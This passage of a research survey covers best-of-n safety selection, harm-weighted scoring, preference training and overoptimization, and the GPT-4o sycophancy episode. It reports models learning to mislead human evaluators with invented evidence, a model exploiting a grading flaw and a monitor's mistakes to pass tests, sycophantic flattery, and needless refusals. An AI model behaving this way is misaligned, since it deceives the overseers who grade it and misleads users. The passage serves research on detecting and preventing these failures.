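In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) use the term *safety hacking* for selecting an unsafe answer that has passed the screen. They prove that if the highest scores among passing drafts come overwhelmingly from unsafe ones, the chance of returning an unsafe answer approaches 100% as the number of drafts grows. This holds even when very few unsafe drafts pass. For example, if one draft in a thousand is unsafe, passes the screen and outscores every safe draft, selecting from 1,000 drafts returns an unsafe answer 63% of the time.

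The researchers measured how often this happens with real models, using 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each prompt, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 screened them. A reward model then ranked the answers that passed, and a separate classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark labelled the top-ranked answer safe or unsafe.

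With one draft, 9.1% of returned answers were unsafe. That share rose to 13.4% when a reward model called Beaver ranked 256 drafts, and fell to 6.8% when Skywork Llama 8B ranked the same drafts. With either model, 1.6% of returned answers were unsafe because no safe draft had passed. The other unsafe answers had outscored a safe draft, and they made up 11.7% of returned answers with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

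The difference probably comes from what the two reward models learned. Beaver's developers trained it to measure helpfulness and used a separate model to measure harm. Skywork Llama 8B scores 96.7% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, so it may have acted as a second safety filter. Wachi and colleagues show that the ranking caused the reversal, but they did not test this explanation.

The figures apply to hard prompts, not to everyday use, and they depend on the HarmBench classifier, which the researchers do not treat as ground truth. With ShieldGemma as the classifier instead, ranking by Beaver still made unsafe answers more common as the pool grew, though by less.

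Selecting less strongly by reward reduces the ranking's effect on safety, whether harmful or helpful. Wachi and colleagues tested a rule that picks at random among the passing drafts but favours those with higher rewards, within a limit on how far the choice can move from a plain random pick. With Beaver, this kept the unsafe share closer to that of a random pick than taking the top score did. With Skywork, the rule weakened a ranking that improved safety, so 8.7% of the answers it returned were unsafe, compared with 6.8% for taking the top score.

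Limits of this kind cannot fix a screen that lets unsafe drafts through. For example, picking at random from the top quarter of passing drafts can at most quadruple the unsafe share. That could raise the share from 0.1% to about 0.4% on the easy prompts, which may be tolerable, but from 9.5% to as much as 38% on the hard ones.

### Balancing helpfulness against harm

In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They found that the two goals often conflict, since an assistant can avoid harm by giving evasive, unhelpful answers. The next year, Josef Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another, the *cost model*, to score harm. It then trains the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit.

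Separate scores show a developer what a single number hides. Khalaf and colleagues note that one reward model has difficulty capturing preferences when safety requirements conflict. But to choose a draft, the system still has to weigh the two scores against each other, usually with

combined score = r − λc,

where r is helpfulness, c is harm cost and λ is the weight on harm.

Suppose a parent asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. One draft declines to answer, another lists the combinations to avoid, and a third lists them and adds instructions for producing a toxic gas. The weight given to safety in scoring the drafts can determine which one is selected.

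| Draft | r | c | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Lists combinations to avoid | 3 | 1 | 3 | **2** | −1 |
| Adds instructions for the gas | 4 | 3 | **4** | 1 | −8 |

The system returns the dangerous instructions if harm has no weight, and refuses a question whose answer could prevent an accident if harm has too much weight. It selects the useful warning at any weight between 0.5 and 3.

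Developers often set λ by hand. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate it from a limit on average harm:

1. Choose the highest acceptable average harm cost, τ.
2. Have the model write several answers to each of a small set of prompts, and record r and c for each.
3. For a trial value of λ, weight the answers to each prompt in proportion to exp((r − λc)/β), where a smaller β favours high scores more strongly. Calculate the average cost with these weights.
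4. If the average cost is above τ, raise λ. If it is below, lower λ, but never below zero. Repeat until the two match.

The search works because the average cost never rises as λ increases. It uses the weights of soft best-of-n, but the researchers also used the resulting λ with plain best-of-n. For Llama-3.2-3B, the search gave a λ of 0.6, and the selected answers met the limit. With λ at 0, the selected answers were highly harmful. At 2.0, they were less helpful and only slightly safer than at 0.6. Safe RLHF, which changes the chatbot's weights, gave a better balance than any of the selection methods.

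Those results come from other reward and cost models. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers, its ratings of best-of-n hardly changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate scoring models. Both of its ratings therefore seem to reflect a single judgement of overall quality.

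That is plausible, but changing λ may instead have improved the scores more than it improved safety. Chittepu and colleagues selected answers using scorers they trained on BeaverTails, a dataset from the research group that also released the scoring models. Both sets of models could therefore miss the same problems. Human ratings of the selected answers would help settle which explanation is right.

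A limit on average harm also allows rare disasters. A hundred answers that each do 1 unit of harm have the same average as 99 harmless answers and one that does 100 units. If the second pattern is unacceptable, the developer also needs to limit the harm from each answer.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty for exceeding a harm limit instead of calibrating a weight. When this penalty was used to choose the best of ten drafts, over 90% of the answers were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. The method also fine-tunes the chatbot for safety, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

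### Constraints during generation

Checking answers only once they are complete wastes computation on those that went wrong in the first sentence. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes InferenceGuard, a system that checks answers as the model writes them. Each answer starts with a safety budget of 10 points. The model writes many continuations of 32 tokens each, and a separate model deducts points for harmful content. A continuation that uses up the budget gets a very large penalty. The system keeps the best quarter and repeats from there. A small additional network can predict whether an unfinished answer is likely to stay within its budget.

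InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of answers within the safety budget for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which already had it. But the same cost model guided the search and graded the results, so we can't tell from these figures how many answers a person would consider safe.

The "almost surely" in the title comes from a theorem about an ideal solution to the search problem. If a solution with finite cost exists, the ideal solution stays within budget with probability 1. The theorem measures harm by the cost model's score, so an answer whose danger the cost model misses counts as safe. The practical search also falls short of the ideal, since 9% of Alpaca answers went over budget.

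Checking unfinished answers takes computation that could instead be used to generate additional complete ones. Qiu and colleagues compared these options using Llama 3 8B and two collections of harmful prompts, under an attack that bypasses the model's safety training. Every selection method in the table had the same computing budget.

| Method | Unsafe answers, Ai2 Refusals | Unsafe answers, Harmful HEx-PHI |
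|---|---|---|
| No selection | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Best-of-n | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search explore partial answers and extend the promising ones. They often beat best-of-n in mathematics, but they did worse on safety. Qiu and colleagues found that the searches used too much of their computation on the safety scorer, which had to run separately for every possible next token. SAFFRON-1 uses a modified scorer that rates all possible next tokens in one pass, which leaves more computation for exploring answers.

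The model wrote at most 32 tokens per answer, so the test could not show whether an answer that began safely would become harmful later. Even the best method returned an unsafe answer to about 41% of the prompts in the harder set. Selection reduced the harm considerably but came far from replacing a model that reliably declines such requests.

### Needless refusals

The easiest way to do well on a set of harmful requests is to refuse all of them. Wachi et al. and Qiu et al. both used such requests, so their unsafe-answer rates don't show how often the systems would refuse harmless questions. The safety set that Malik et al. built for RewardBench 2 has the same limitation, since it favours a scorer that always prefers refusals.

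A screen with a low average rate of false alarms can still raise them often on some prompts. The screen in the earlier example rejects only 5% of safe drafts overall, but it might reject 60% of them on a novelist's question about historical poisonings. The novelist would then get a refusal 60% of the time with one draft, and 1.7% of the time with eight if the rejections are independent. But if the screen reacts to the subject itself, it will reject all eight, and generating more drafts will not help.

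Ji and colleagues compared InferenceGuard with methods that subtracted a harm penalty, and saw signs that these methods were too cautious with answers that were already safe, and so less helpful. One of them, which chose one token at a time, produced mostly very short answers because stopping early avoided further penalties. The researchers used the same penalty weight, 5, for all these methods, which might have done better with a calibrated weight.

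Refusals also differ in how useful they are. Qiu and colleagues compared SAFFRON-1 with DeepAlign, a safety training method. About 77% of DeepAlign's answers to one set of harmful prompts began with "I cannot fulfill your request". In the examples Qiu and colleagues chose to show, SAFFRON-1's answers were more varied and sometimes more helpful. For example, one directed a suicidal user to a crisis line.

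Some of the selected answers were safe but untrue. One called the model "a human rights advocate" and another "a professional ethics enthusiast". The examples don't show whether such phrases raised the safety score, but a scorer that measures only harm isn't designed to penalise them. A developer can test whether they do by adding moral declarations to otherwise identical answers and comparing the scores, as Fein and colleagues did with hedging.

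### Harm that a single answer doesn't reveal

A scorer judges an answer using only the information it receives. The maximum dose of a painkiller is useful to a nurse and dangerous to someone planning an overdose. If the scorer sees only the latest question, and not an earlier message in which the second person described feeling hopeless, it will give the same answer the same score in both cases. Showing it the whole conversation helps, but it still can't take account of what the user never mentions.

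Whether an output is harmful can also depend on how it is used later. A command that deletes a folder is harmless in a test environment but disastrous if the folder holds a company's only copy of its records. An AI agent may write that command several steps before anything runs it. A scorer can rate a complete plan if the agent writes one in advance, but many agents choose each step only after seeing the last result. Wachi and colleagues' results do not cover agents that work step by step. The researchers suggest that repeatedly steering an agent towards high scores could amplify a screen's errors more than a single round of selection does, but they have not tested this.

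Finally, answers that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable result. If a screen allows a harm score of up to 2 per answer, ten answers that each score 1 will all pass, with a total of 10. InferenceGuard limits the total harm score within one answer, and a developer could extend the limit to a whole conversation. That would still miss a dangerous procedure divided into steps that each score zero, or a user who asks for each step from a different account.

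## Training a model on the outputs that reviewers prefer

Best-of-n and safety screens have to run for every prompt. Developers can instead change a model's weights so that its first draft resembles the drafts a scorer would have picked. Three methods are common.

### Fine-tuning on the top-scored drafts

The simplest way is to turn best-of-n into training data:

1. Draw n drafts for each of many prompts.
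2. Score them and keep the top draft for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model to write those drafts, as if people had written them as examples.
4. If desired, repeat from step 1 with the new model.

Gaebler and colleagues used this method with their rubric to reduce sycophancy. If a model learned to imitate the selected outputs perfectly, a single output from it would be right as often as a best-of-n pick from the original model.

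Repeating the process compounds the selection. Choosing the better of two drafts from a model that already writes best-of-two drafts is equivalent to choosing the best of four from the original model. If the scorer gives 1 to correct drafts (60% of the original model's drafts), 0 to plainly wrong ones (30%) and 2 to persuasive wrong ones (10%), one round with two drafts per prompt raises the correct share from 60% to 72%. A second round lowers it to 65%, a third to 43% and a sixth to 0.1%. No single round looks like strong selection, because each compares only two drafts per prompt.

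### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, where the first method uses only the identity of the winner. Each step of training works like this:

1. The current model writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores it.
3. The training program subtracts a penalty, which is the logarithm of (the answer's current probability ÷ its probability under the base model), divided by β.
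4. The program adjusts the weights so that answers with a high net score become more likely and answers with a low one become less likely.

Averaged over answers, the logarithm in step 3 is the KL divergence from the base model. Training therefore tries to maximize

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence.

A larger β weakens the penalty and trains the model more strongly towards the outputs that reviewers prefer. Papers on direct preference optimization usually use β for the weight of the penalty, which is 1/β here.

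For each prompt, this objective has an exact best solution. In the notation of Shapira and colleagues, it is

new probability of y = base probability of y × exp(β × r(x, y)) ÷ Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. This is the best solution because the objective equals (log Z − D) ÷ β, where D is the KL divergence of the trained model from the solution. Training cannot change Z, and D is smallest, at zero, when the two match.

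These are the same weights that soft best-of-n uses, but they apply to every possible answer instead of a pool of drafts. In the three-type example, they give the following results.

| β | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasive but wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 19% | 17% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 61% | 11% | 28% | 1.16 |
| 2 | 43% | 3% | 54% | 1.51 |
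| 3 | 23% | 1% | 77% | 1.76 |

The average reward rises in every row, so a developer who tracked only the reward would see steady progress while accuracy fell by more than half.

Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the average of exp(βr) is higher among answers that show the behaviour than among the rest. In the example, that average is exp(β) for correct answers and (0.3 + 0.1 × exp(2β)) ÷ 0.4 for wrong ones. The two are equal at β = log 3, or about 1.10. Training with a larger β leaves the model less accurate than it was at the start.

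When β is small, the average reward of each group determines the direction of the change. Correct answers have an average reward of 1 here and wrong ones 0.5, so light training favours correct answers. As β grows, the highest rewards determine the direction instead, as in best-of-n with many drafts.

### Direct preference optimization

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the repeated writing and scoring of answers. They took the formula for the best solution and solved it for the reward:

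r(x, y) = (1/β) × log(new probability of y ÷ base probability of y) + (1/β) × log Z.

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term with Z is the same for both, so it cancels. If c stands for the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability, the loss on one comparison is

loss = −log σ((1/β) × [log c(preferred) − log c(rejected)]).

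Developers collect comparisons, calculate how likely each answer is under the base model, and adjust the weights to lower the average loss. Pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the method was much simpler to run than reinforcement learning and worked at least as well on summarization and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

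Suppose β is 1 and a reviewer preferred a correction of the ten-percent myth to a list of brain exercises. Before training, both factors are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the correction and halves that of the list, the loss falls to 0.22. But it also falls to 0.22 if the probability of the correction halves and that of the list drops to an eighth, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the two factors. In that case both answers become rarer, and the loss does not determine which outputs become more likely instead.

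### How training differs from selecting once

Best-of-n selection leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a developer who finds a fault in the scorer can stop using it. Training on the scorer's preferences puts the fault into the weights, where it can affect every later answer, including answers to prompts unlike those in the training data. Removing it then takes more training or a return to an older copy of the model.

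Training can also make an answer common that the base model almost never gave. Suppose one answer in a million exploits a weakness in the reward model and scores 5, while every other answer scores 0. With 64 drafts per prompt, the exploit appears in the pool for about one prompt in 16,000. The ideal solution with β = 3 multiplies the exploit's odds by exp(3 × 5), or about 3.3 million, which raises its probability to 77%. Best-of-n would need about 1.5 million drafts per prompt to return it that often.

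Real training only approximates this solution, and the model usually has to produce an exploit by chance before training can reward it. But a training run includes many thousands of answers, and rewarding an exploit once makes the model more likely to use it again. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so a trick that is rewarded on one problem can spread to problems where it isn't needed.

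### A test on people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on whether training for approval makes models more misleading. The researchers asked people to judge a model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning, and checked those judgments against ground truth. They never asked for deception or directly rewarded it, whereas Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to deceive.

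The study used two tasks. QuALITY is a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. APPS is a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

For each task, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model (Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek Coder for the programs), then applied reinforcement learning. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions and the other trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

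Each program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The correlation between the reward and the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

Thirty-five experienced readers, hired online, judged the answers to the questions and had the passage and three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs and had ten minutes for each, during which they could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew which outputs came from the trained model. Each task had a sample of 250 questions.

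| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became more convincing in all three cases, but their correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

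Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two question-answering cases and for 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the increase. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it.

Before training, the question-answering model's invented evidence was often irrelevant, and some of its arguments switched sides halfway through. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, including false statistics, was more believable. On programming tasks, the trained model's wrong answers had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made them harder to read. They also often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full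 set, while the original model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness and had evaluators judge the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. False approval increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. On QuALITY, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, and the explanations were often so unconvincing that evaluators said they were unsure. The control suggests that the models learned to mislead because of the flawed rewards, not because of reinforcement learning alone.

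The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal numbers, but their detector did little better than chance. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### Missing stories

The strength of this evidence is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the original code and found that the question-answering model received only about the first 482 tokens of each story during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, so they could not reliably reward correct answers.

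Under those conditions, the model had little incentive to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even before reinforcement learning, the published model chose B on 88.5% of questions.

They then fixed the experiment that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. They also changed the reward model's instructions to focus on evidence. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it.

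To separate the causes, a further experiment used the shortened stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, which shows how much the full story had helped. Unlike in the original setup, though, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new instructions must account for that part of the difference.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so their results don't show whether people would find the repaired model's wrong answers more convincing. They also tested only one of the three cases. In the programming task, they found that the training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens. This could have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they doubt that it explains most of the effect.

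In a reply included with an online version of the critique, the original researchers say that reinforcement learning software commonly cuts long texts. They say they withheld the story from the reward models on purpose, to imitate reviewers who have no time to check a long source. An appendix to the original paper does leave the story out of its list of the reward models' inputs, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission.

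The experiment is relevant because many real reviewers can't check what they read, and it shows what training can do when the reward carries almost no information about truth. But the critics are right that it is a poor guide to how much a typical model learns to mislead, since most developers would give the model the text it is asked about. If the control used the same shortened stories, it counts slightly against the critics, because the model could still learn something about correct answers when the reward depended on them.

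Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimizing for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and they note that training on user feedback has already caused this in deployed products.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still overoptimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used direct preference optimization and two related methods, each at seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

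As the models moved further from their starting point, the share of comparisons they won rose and then fell. When the penalty for moving away was weak, this share often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant. IPO, a related method that aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers, was also less prone to this decline.

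If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the results fitted

win rate = d(a − b log d),

a curve that Gao and colleagues had earlier used for reinforcement learning. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact formula. The win rates also measure GPT-4's preferences, and a summary can win without being more accurate.

The usual training statistics did not predict the decline. Among models of the same size, summary quality had no clear relationship with the loss or with the share of comparisons that the model ranked correctly. Penalizing length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

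Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the small number of answers that any dataset can cover. Imagine a prompt with three possible answers, where one reviewer prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has seen the third. The loss is lowest whenever training changes the probabilities of the first two by the same factor. Training can do this by splitting the probability equally between them, or by giving nearly all of it to the unseen third answer.

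Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied cases where the preferred answer becomes less likely during training, which they call *likelihood displacement*. They trained models on single prompts with one-word answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to as low as 3%. This was harmless, because variants such as lower-case "yes" replaced it. When they trained a smaller model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

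This happens because a model represents similar answers with similar internal numbers, so training it to make "Never" less likely also makes "No" less likely. Training also strengthens whatever distinguishes the two words, which can make a word with the opposite meaning more likely.

Training a model on preferred answers can make it less likely to give them. Razin and colleagues used direct preference optimization to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because the training shifted probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. The loss still fell, so a developer who checked only the loss would have thought the training had worked.

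Removing the training pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented this. It worked better than the usual remedy of also fine-tuning the model on the preferred answers. This similarity matters when both answers come from the same model, since two drafts of the same refusal may be nearly identical.

A model's answers can improve even as the preferred answers in its training data become less likely. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, summaries improved at first as the probability of those preferred answers fell, and only later got worse. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) treats this fall, called likelihood displacement, as a common form of overoptimization, but reports that these training methods generally improve a model's answers despite it. The paper proposes adding a term to the loss to track the probability that goes to answers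 outside the data.

### Rewards from tests and facts

Developers can train a model on whether its answers are correct instead of on which answers reviewers prefer. In a control experiment by Wen and colleagues, this raised accuracy without making wrong answers much more convincing. After Bagirov and colleagues trained a coding model on test results, it solved more problems on its first attempt, but its coverage fell.

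Such training is still limited by which answers pass the check. If every passing answer gets a reward of 1 and every failing one gets 0, the ideal solution with a very large β contains only passing answers, in the same relative proportions as before training. The fraction of these that are correct is Iyengar's precision ceiling. On a problem the model never solves, only wrong answers can get the reward, so the ideal solution contains only wrong answers.

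*Steering RL Training*, a report from a research training programme, shows how quickly a model can find such answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems and rewarded it for passing tests. They deliberately left a flaw that let a submitted solution interfere with its own grading. They didn't tell the model about the flaw, although the prompt named the function that ran the tests.

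Before training, the model exploited the flaw, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. With 256 answers per training step, that is about one such answer every four or five steps. In every run, the model found the flaw within about 80 to 100 steps. After training, 79% of answers exploited it and failed the real tests. The figure was about 0% when the researchers trained the model without the flaw.

Another 14% of answers solved the problem correctly but still tried to interfere with the grading. Selecting separately on each problem would not favour these answers over ordinary correct solutions, since both earn the same reward. This suggests the model had learned a general habit of interfering with grading.

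The researchers then tested monitors that flagged exploits during training. They either subtracted points from flagged answers or excluded those answers from training. With a perfect monitor, subtracting points kept exploits near 0%, and excluding answers kept them at 0.9%. The models also became better at programming than one trained without the flaw.

Less accurate monitors could still prevent exploits, but a monitor's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would. When the researchers made a perfect monitor wrong 10% of the time, the model learned the exploit in one of three runs, and the average exploit rate was 15%. A probe of the model's internal numbers was right only 80% of the time, yet subtracting points based on its output kept the exploit rate at 0%. Monitors that were wrong more often also tended to reduce the model's programming ability, because they penalised honest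 solutions. In some runs, the model learned to exploit the monitor's mistakes. With only three runs per setting, the comparisons between monitors are uncertain.

Checking only the final answer to a factual question rewards a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that this can encourage guessing and invented explanations.

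The scoring rule can also discourage honesty about uncertainty. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know", so training favours the guess. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, guessing scores better on average only when the chance of being right is above c ÷ (1 + c), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. The developer still needs to know which answers are wrong, and for many questions that people ask chatbots, there is no cheap way to find out.

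## What happens when users or audiences do the selecting

User ratings are plentiful and cost almost nothing. A developer can choose between answers or train a model based on whether a chatbot user clicks a thumbs-up, a shopper buys the product or a voter comes to like a candidate more. But these ratings come from the person the answer has to please or persuade, and a false answer loses approval only if that person notices it is false.

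Suppose some users ask how to train the unused ninety percent of their brain, and 60% of them would approve of an answer that corrects the false premise. A list of exercises would win approval from 90% of those who don't notice the false premise and none of those who do. If a share d of users notice it, then 0.9 × (1 − d) of all these users would approve of the list, which is higher than the correction's 60% whenever d is below one third. For this question d is probably tiny, since most people who ask it believe the myth.

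Wen and colleagues found that paid reviewers also miss errors, but ordinary users have even less reason to check an answer and can select it as soon as they have read it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first account of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, describes what changed in training.

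The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

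An extra signal can have this effect even if the main one stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 1 point above a flattering answer, and the clicks put the flattering answer 1.5 points ahead. With a weight of w on the clicks and 1 − w on the main signal, the correction leads by

(1 − w) − 1.5w = 1 − 2.5w,

so flattery earns the higher reward once w is above 0.4. The combined reward then has the tilt towards agreement that Shapira and colleagues describe.

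Neither account gives the real weights or reports an experiment that tested the changes one at a time, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so the clicks may have played a large or small part. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured a similar effect in 14 models, where placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

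Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it required for a launch tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, in which the small number of users given the new model seemed to like it, based on how their clicks, preferences and usage compared with those of other users.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because, like the new reward signal, it relied on users' approval. It was in effect best-of-two selection between whole models. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on such a test whether its answers have become better or only more agreeable.

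Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Their worries were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers rather than these impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

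The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, to try some models on volunteers first, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations.

The first account also included a promise to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help when users discover that an answer was bad, but users who never find out may stay satisfied.

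### Later reports from OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company graded answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

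The share of factual claims containing an error was also 26% lower than for GPT-4o, so OpenAI reduced flattery without making the model less accurate. The size of the drop in sycophancy is harder to judge. The live figures are relative, so they don't show how common sycophancy was at the start. If the same grader supplied both the training reward and the test scores, some of the improvement may also reflect answers that suit the grader.

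In GPT-5, users' preferences still help determine which model answers each question. OpenAI continuously trains the router that makes this choice on signals that include when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness.

The *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covers an update OpenAI made that October with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The company says the update cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also created a new test set on emotional reliance.

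A newer method tests a model on real conversations without waiting for users' verdicts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes taking past conversations with GPT-5.5, having the new model rewrite the final answer, and grading the result automatically. OpenAI forecast that disallowed responses on mental health would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02%. Because the method replaces only the last answer, it can't show how a conversation would have developed with the new model from the beginning, which matters if flattery builds up over many turns.

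All these figures come from the company that makes the product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an independent audit of chatbot interfaces, notes that, apart from a few company reports, there is little clarity about how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users.

### The appeal of flattering advice

Myra Cheng and colleagues tested directly whether people like being flattered, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They first found that 11 models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot.

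People who received flattering advice became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who selected on any of those three ratings would have chosen the flattering version.

In the real conflicts, the researchers heard only one side, so they couldn't tell who was right. The experiment shows that people like flattery and that it changes their judgement, but not how often it leads them to a false conclusion.

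In other work from 2025, Cheng and colleagues defined *social sycophancy* as excessive protection of a user's self-image. Rehani and colleagues list the five behaviours in that definition: validating feelings, taking the user's side in a moral conflict, hedging, avoiding direct recommendations and accepting the user's framing. Language models scored well above people on all five. Readers in Rehani and colleagues' study tended to see more empathy in the more sycophantic chatbots, so training flattery out of a chatbot could also make it seem less warm.

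The effect is weaker in ordinary preference data. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues reported in 2026 that preferred answers in four datasets were only slightly more socially sycophantic than rejected ones. The experiments compared a deliberately flattering chatbot with one that wasn't, while the two answers in an ordinary comparison may be about equally flattering.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

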